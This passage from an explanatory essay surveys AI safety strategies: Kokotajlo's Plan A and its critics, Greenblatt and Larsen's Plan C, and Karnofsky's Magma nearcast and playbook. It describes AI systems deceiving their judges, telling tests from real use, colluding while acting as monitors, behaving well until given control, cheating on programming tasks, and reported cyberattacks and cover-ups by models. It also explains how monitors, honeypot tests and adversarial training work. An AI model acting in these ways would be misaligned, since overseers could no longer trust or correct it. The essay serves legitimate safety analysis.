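Kokotajlo's team has three main reasons for not simply stopping AI development. Treaties break down, as nuclear arms control between the US and Russia did after a few decades. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after a little more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI would eventually need so little hardware that nobody could police it. A rival proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades,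 and presents the full treaty as an end goal that governments could reach in stages. Kokotajlo's team includes a shutdown, called Plan S, among its alternatives. In passages quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the team says Plan S is the better choice for anyone who expects a deal to last and thinks more capable AIs would add little to safety research.

### The odds and the critics

According to 80,000 Hours, the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply about a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended publishing the plan anyway, saying it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

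Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites another of the team's estimates, a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that is right and the risk of catastrophe is only 15%, more than two-thirds of those failures must end without catastrophe. The plan therefore depends heavily on destroying the new data centres, which is meant to return both countries to where they started. Friedman thinks the data centres' vulnerability could instead tempt a government to strike first or lead it to act on a false alarm.

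His larger complaint is that a plan meant as a stress test cannot assume the political change it needs. The terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, and better inspections would not resolve that conflict.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to forbid it, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to give a rival such power over their economies on those terms. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement is better than the status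 quo, and that he would gladly adopt a better one. The critic also fears that inspectors with access to the world's AI computing could watch almost everything people do. Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and says the plan could work with much more private use than the scenario allows.

Critics also disagree about openness. A researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, argues in Planned Obsolescence that publishing all research would let outsiders find dangers they had not known to ask about. The researcher expects a weaker system based on outside audits, since full openness would destroy trade secrets worth enormous sums. In the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader instead wanted legal limits on sharing discoveries, because an efficient enough algorithm could make control of data centres useless. Kokotajlo was open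 to this if there were the political will, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts, called the scenario's framing selective optimism because readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are forecasts. The distinction matters because the two governments' wise decisions count in the plan's favour if they are a forecast, but if they are only a hope, somebody still has to work out how to bring them about. Kokotajlo described one such gap to Lawfare, saying he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation would probably make a deal easier to reach.

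### If the preferred plan fails

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of Plan A's six authors, also drafted an alignment roadmap for a world without a deal. In this scenario, which they call Plan C, a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. They advise the company to keep improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over safety research and the development of its successors. The company should then stop and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. After that, it should deliberately hand over the management of further AI development, keeping some of the lead so that the AIs aren't rushed either. Throughout, it should use its AIs to gain more time, for example by improving the technology for verifying an international agreement, which could still move the world toward Plan A.

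If alignment looks too hard, the company could stop and let itself be overtaken, then give its safety research to whoever is ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think company leaders are very unlikely to accept this. They offer the roadmap as the best use of limited time, and say the most likely result of following it is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. They also expect real companies to do worse, by pushing ahead too fast and gradually losing control without choosing to hand it over.

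### Leaving some links for later

Both plans leave their hardest step, aligning superintelligence, largely to future AIs. Strategy researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued for leaving more problems to future AIs. They expect AI to multiply the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Work done now on questions that can wait until then may be worth orders of magnitude less than work that helps beforehand. They would therefore focus on the early period, including how AI will affect institutions and which early choices will be hard to reverse. They would give much less attention to superintelligence alignment and space governance, but still some in case AI never provides the expected help.

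One reader replied that uncertainty greatly weakens the argument. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question, and otherwise nobody adds much, the expected value of working on it now falls only by about half. The best project on a later question could easily be more than twice as good as the best on an early one, in which case it should still come first. At a 90% chance, the value falls about tenfold, but the reader thought such confidence was rarely justified, because AI might be slow to master conceptual work or outsiders might lack access to the best systems. If returns are logarithmic, as assumed earlier when dividing effort between approaches, a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken by later AI work should still get half as much work as an equally important one that cannot wait.

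One of the Forethought researchers accepted the arithmetic but thought confidence above 90% was often reasonable. The researcher also suggested that people working on later questions should plan specifically for worlds in which AI help fails to arrive, and ask how much they could change there. Another reader pointed out that some preparations, such as building defences against biological attack or forming political coalitions, take a long time however good the research becomes. Plan A also has slow steps. Alexander estimates that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so governments that wait for better AI to design their strategy could have no way to check a deal when they want one.

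## Holden Karnofsky's plans for AI that arrives soon

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and found it hard to say which work deserved money. An action that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. For example, everybody should slow down if the main danger is that companies build AI they cannot control, but the more careful developers may need to hurry if the main danger is that a reckless company or an authoritarian government builds powerful AI first.

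Karnofsky could not settle this by studying a technology that might be decades away, so he asked the easier question of what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, perhaps because companies built it soon with roughly their present methods. He called this a nearcast, after FiveThirtyEight's "Now-Cast", which estimated who would win an election held that day. A nowcast is easier than a forecast because it doesn't require guessing what will happen before polling day.

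Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, all speculative. A nearcast gives planners a starting point, from which they can ask how the real future will differ and what that changes. It also directs attention to a high-stakes case, because AI that arrived soon would surprise most people and leave little time to react. Finally, planners who repeat the exercise can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from that. He did not consider this a "good" feedback loop, but AI strategy has few others.

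Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, gives another reason to focus on AI that arrives soon. People who plan for it to arrive in 2030 are only postponing the work on 2040, because they can revise their strategy if it doesn't arrive in 2030. He still wants the field as a whole to study a range of futures, since studying any one of them probably has diminishing returns.

### A company called Magma

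Karnofsky's nearcast centers on an imaginary company called Magma, which he borrowed from an analysis by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. (*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* has a plan for a developer of the same name.) Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it by human feedback on diverse tasks, with people approving or disapproving of its work until it reliably earns approval. Researchers still know little about what goes on inside it. Magma can spend 6 to 24 months making a system safer before a competitor releases a similar one, because it has a large lead or because its closest rivals are also careful.

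Cotra argued that the simplest version of this training leads to an AI takeover, and Karnofsky adopted her argument in his nearcast. An AI that earns reward for impressing its judges can sometimes earn more by deceiving them. If developers penalise every deception they find, they may teach the AI to deceive only when nobody will notice.

Karnofsky thought the scenario was unrealistic in assuming that the world would still look like today's a year before transformative AI. That would require an extremely abrupt change, and he expected a slower one. He kept the assumption because a few momentous decisions are easier to think through than a long series of small ones.

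### Making Magma's own AI safe

Karnofsky (2022) begins *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* with Magma's dilemma. Magma may cause a catastrophe if it releases its AI ("action risk"), but if it holds back, a less careful developer may cause one ("inaction risk").

He then reasons backward to the AIs Magma needs to reduce the danger from others. They must be powerful enough to find security holes, speed up alignment research and help governments monitor one another. People can rely on such AIs only if they answer honestly, let people correct them or shut them down, and explain their work well enough for people to follow it. Ideally, the AIs would also want what people would want if people understood everything the AIs understand, but nobody knows how to recognise such an AI, let alone train one.

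Magma therefore has to give accurate feedback, for instance by splitting hard tasks into pieces that people can check. It also has to search for inputs that make the AI misbehave and penalise the behaviour (adversarial training). If Magma deals with the worst 1% of cases, then the worst 1% of those, and so on for five rounds, it reaches behaviour that occurs in about one in ten billion training cases (0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). Karnofsky does not conclude that the risk in real use is that low, because the AI would have chances to seize power that it never had in training, and a capable AI might recognise the difference.

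So Magma also needs tests that would tempt a misaligned AI to reveal itself. In one, Magma gives an AI a chance to take over a virtual world, and promises to spend $10 million running that world and then shut the AI down, whatever it does. An AI that wants power then has a reason to take over the virtual world while it can, although it might still behave well in the hope that some later AI will reward it. Karnofsky would also keep some tools for reading a model's internal activity out of training and use them only for tests, for the same reason Nanda gave in defending audits.

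Much of the plan relies on using AIs to watch other AIs. Magma would give the watchers different abilities, incentives and information to make it harder for them to conspire. This could fail if people can't tell which AI is right in a dispute, or if AIs cover for one another in exchange for favours once AIs are in charge. Karnofsky left open whether either problem would arise. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

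### Using safe AI while others build unsafe AI

Even if Magma succeeds, someone else can build a dangerous system. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem, and to work through it he added a second imaginary body, the IAIA (International AI Agency). It tracks advanced AI projects and tries to change or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty.

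Before safe, powerful AI exists, Magma should guard its systems against theft, make deals or even merge with rivals to ease the race, and publish evidence about the danger. It should be much more careful about sharing information that would mainly help others build AI faster. Once Magma has a powerful, trustworthy AI, it can use that AI to patch security holes, spot misaligned AIs in operation and help the IAIA enforce its rules. Karnofsky hoped that safe systems would then attract most of the money and users, which would fund better versions of them.

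That hope fails if a few dangerous systems can do catastrophic damage no matter how many safe ones exist. In that case, he would want governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe because others were about to deploy something worse. He wanted a very high bar for this decision, since any developer is likely to think the world is better off if it acts first.

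Karnofsky used the scenario to identify tasks for 2022. He thought somebody should work out how to monitor AI projects worldwide and how to judge whether a system is dangerous, and that AI companies should greatly improve their security. He thought it was too early to campaign for an actual regulator. The weakest part of the exercise is its assumption that Magma and the IAIA both mean well, act competently and trust each other. Karnofsky assumed this on purpose, to show as many useful strategies as possible, but the exercise doesn't explain how such a company or agency would come to exist.

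### The playbook

In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that he preferred to think of a playbook instead of a plan. He thought people need a plan when failure is the default and several things must all go right. He did not think AI was like that, so he looked for interventions that would each help even if people neglected the others. That way, one failure would not waste the rest of the work.

| Intervention | What some progress could do | What great success could do | Main worry |
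|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make feedback accurate enough for AIs of roughly human ability | Provide a cheap method that still works on far more capable AIs | AIs may outgrow their supervisors too quickly |
| Standards and monitoring | Make it awkward to release a system without evidence that it is safe | Give governments rules that they can adopt and enforce internationally | Careful companies slow down and careless ones overtake them |
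| A successful, careful AI company | Develop practices that rivals copy, and fund safety work | Gain a lead of several months and spend it on automated safety research | Outsiders can't be sure that its leaders deserve trust |
| Information security | Make it slow and unreliable to steal a powerful AI | Contain even a misaligned AI | Determined states may get through anyway |

Karnofsky expected early standards to be vague and easy to evade, but thought they could still change what companies do. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) similarly argues that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

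The careful company is the most disputed intervention because it has to take part in the race. One reader feared that every AI company would consider itself the careful one, and doubted that any would know when to stop improving its AI and turn to safety. Karnofsky agreed that the careful company was the trickiest intervention and had the most potential for harm. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned a significant share of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

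### Success without dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of misaligned AI, had suggested that humanity was doomed but should at least die "with dignity" by fighting hard to survive. Karnofsky answered in 2023 with "success without dignity", the idea that the world might handle AI very badly and still avoid disaster. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the safety field barely grew and made no surprising discoveries.

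Karnofsky suggested that AIs of roughly human ability might be fairly easy to align. They learn many human concepts from text, including what a supervisor wants, and a little more training might be enough to make them act on it. Companies would also have commercial reasons to test them rigorously. Huge numbers of these AIs could then work on alignment, decisively demonstrate the danger, or make computer systems much harder to attack. Karnofsky noted that most successful human efforts look messy up close, and that a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria.

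Karnofsky listed three main objections. AIs might become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone has safe human-level AIs. It might be impossible to build a human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. A few misaligned AIs could also cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them. He thought each objection was plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. If the three are independent and each is 50% likely, the chance that all are wrong is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each is 80% likely, the chance is 0.2³, or less than 1%. People who disagree moderately about each objection can therefore differ greatly in how hopeful they are overall.

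Estimates of the chance of success also affect which work seems worthwhile. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, an effort that raises a 50% chance to 55% would raise a 10% chance to about 12% and a 1% chance to only about 1.2%. Karnofsky thinks humanity is somewhere on the steep part, so he values many modest improvements, including unglamorous work on security, public communication and relations with regulators. People who think humanity is at the bottom of the curve have more reason to buy time and look for a brilliant new idea.

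Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much closer to that second view. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky takes their reasoning to be that a sufficiently capable AI will ruthlessly pursue some goal, and that everyone dies unless the goal is exactly right, so partial alignment is worth almost nothing. Soares argued to him that an AI that only learns to predict text would either fall short of human intelligence or acquire power-seeking motives before reaching it. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this position and failed, though in 2023 he could imagine coming to hold Soares's view with about 70% confidence after much more thought.

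Some of Karnofsky's concessions support their case. He accepts that if AIs become far more capable than the people and systems supervising them, probably none of Magma's measures would work. He also told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI's best strategy may be to behave well until people have put it in charge of almost everything, in which case years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it was safe. He replies that humans have plenty of bad motives and still do useful work without trying to conquer the world. The comparison works best for AIs of roughly human ability, and he is much less sure that it holds for more capable ones.

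### Objections to the method

Karnofsky himself raised the most general objection, that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures and that most of the best human knowledge comes from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. But he thought the evidence against futurism was fairly weak, partly because earlier futurists rarely put probabilities on their predictions, as good forecasters now do. He also thought valuable ideas often come from people who try to be reasonable about a neglected question without worrying whether their method has a good record. Some broad trends are predictable even when the details are not, just as a scientist can expect the climate to warm over decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

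One reader thought the name was misleading because it seemed to lend nearcasting the credibility of weather and election nowcasts, which have a track record and decent feedback, when nearcasting had neither. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The complaint is fair, and Karnofsky concedes much of it by making only modest claims for the feedback loop. An election eventually shows how good the polling was, but nobody will ever learn whether Magma's plan would have worked in 2022. Another reader found the approach interesting but wanted more rigour, with planners writing out their assumptions and keeping track of arguments and rebuttals.

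### How the assumptions have held up

The nearcast's broad technical picture remains accurate. Developers still train large neural networks by trial and error, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 30% a year that Karnofsky used as his mark of explosive change.

His view of how AI is trained has changed more. In 2023 he was reassured that leading models had received only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", the stage that rewards an AI for succeeding at tasks. He guessed that this would get worse, and by 2025 reinforcement learning had become a major part of training. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had expected more dangerous training, in which companies would tell an AI to make money by any means over a long period and reward it for the result. Instead, they mostly used short tasks with checkable answers, especially in programming. He thought this might teach an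 AI to fake success without teaching it to gather power, and that companies might automate AI research before they tried anything more open-ended. He was not confident that this approach would last, and he expected the tasks to get longer.

Karnofsky also relied on how little power-seeking anyone had observed in 2025. That evidence is less reassuring now, given the cyberattacks and cover-ups that Anthropic's interpretability team has since reported. They are closer to the behaviour he feared than the cheating on programming tasks he described in 2025, though they don't show that any model wanted to take over the world.

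Karnofsky warned in 2022 that a capable AI might learn to tell tests from real use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2025. Researchers can now see more of what happens inside an AI than Magma could, and Lindsey's group used that ability for testing, as Karnofsky had recommended.

Karnofsky doubted from the start that AI would go from below the least capable human to beyond Einstein almost at once. Some people had expected that abrupt transition, but it now looks less likely than it did. By July 2025, he said, researchers had already had more than two years with models that were clever enough to be worth studying but could not take over. Progress could still speed up sharply if AI does most AI research.

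Karnofsky's assumptions about how people would behave have held up worst. In 2022 he saw a solid hope that all the leading companies would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. Three years later he said many developers don't want to slow down, and he rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. The 6 to 24 months he gave Magma also look generous compared with the 1 to 12 months that Greenblatt and Larsen allow in their roadmap. With less time, a company would probably have to give up the slowest measures first, such as building a secure operating system.

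### What Karnofsky recommends from Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July, he was more hopeful than before about the technology and less hopeful about society's response. 80,000 Hours summarises his view as roughly even odds of a good outcome even if humanity stays reckless.

Karnofsky also thinks safety work has changed. Safety researchers once had to choose mainly between theorising about alignment and persuading other people to care. He now lists 39 concrete projects, including training deceptive models to study them, blocking attempts to get around safeguards, and stopping anyone from planting secret loyalties in an AI. People working on these problems can find out whether they have solved them. Wiblin quotes him as saying that nobody has to be a "conceptual self-starter" any more.

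Karnofsky has a large financial interest in some of these opinions, through his job and his wife's position as a founder and president of Anthropic. This matters little for his claim that safety work has become easier to measure, since Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its proxy tasks on the same change. It matters much more for his argument that careful people should help a company like Anthropic compete. He says that if everyone who shares his fears left AI development, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. Critics reply that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier push its rivals to go faster, which could cancel out much of the good its safety research does.

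Karnofsky does not expect companies to solve the problem alone, and he sees no way to reach low risk unless government policy plays an important part. He would like the whole field to move more slowly and hopes that campaigners for strict international rules succeed.
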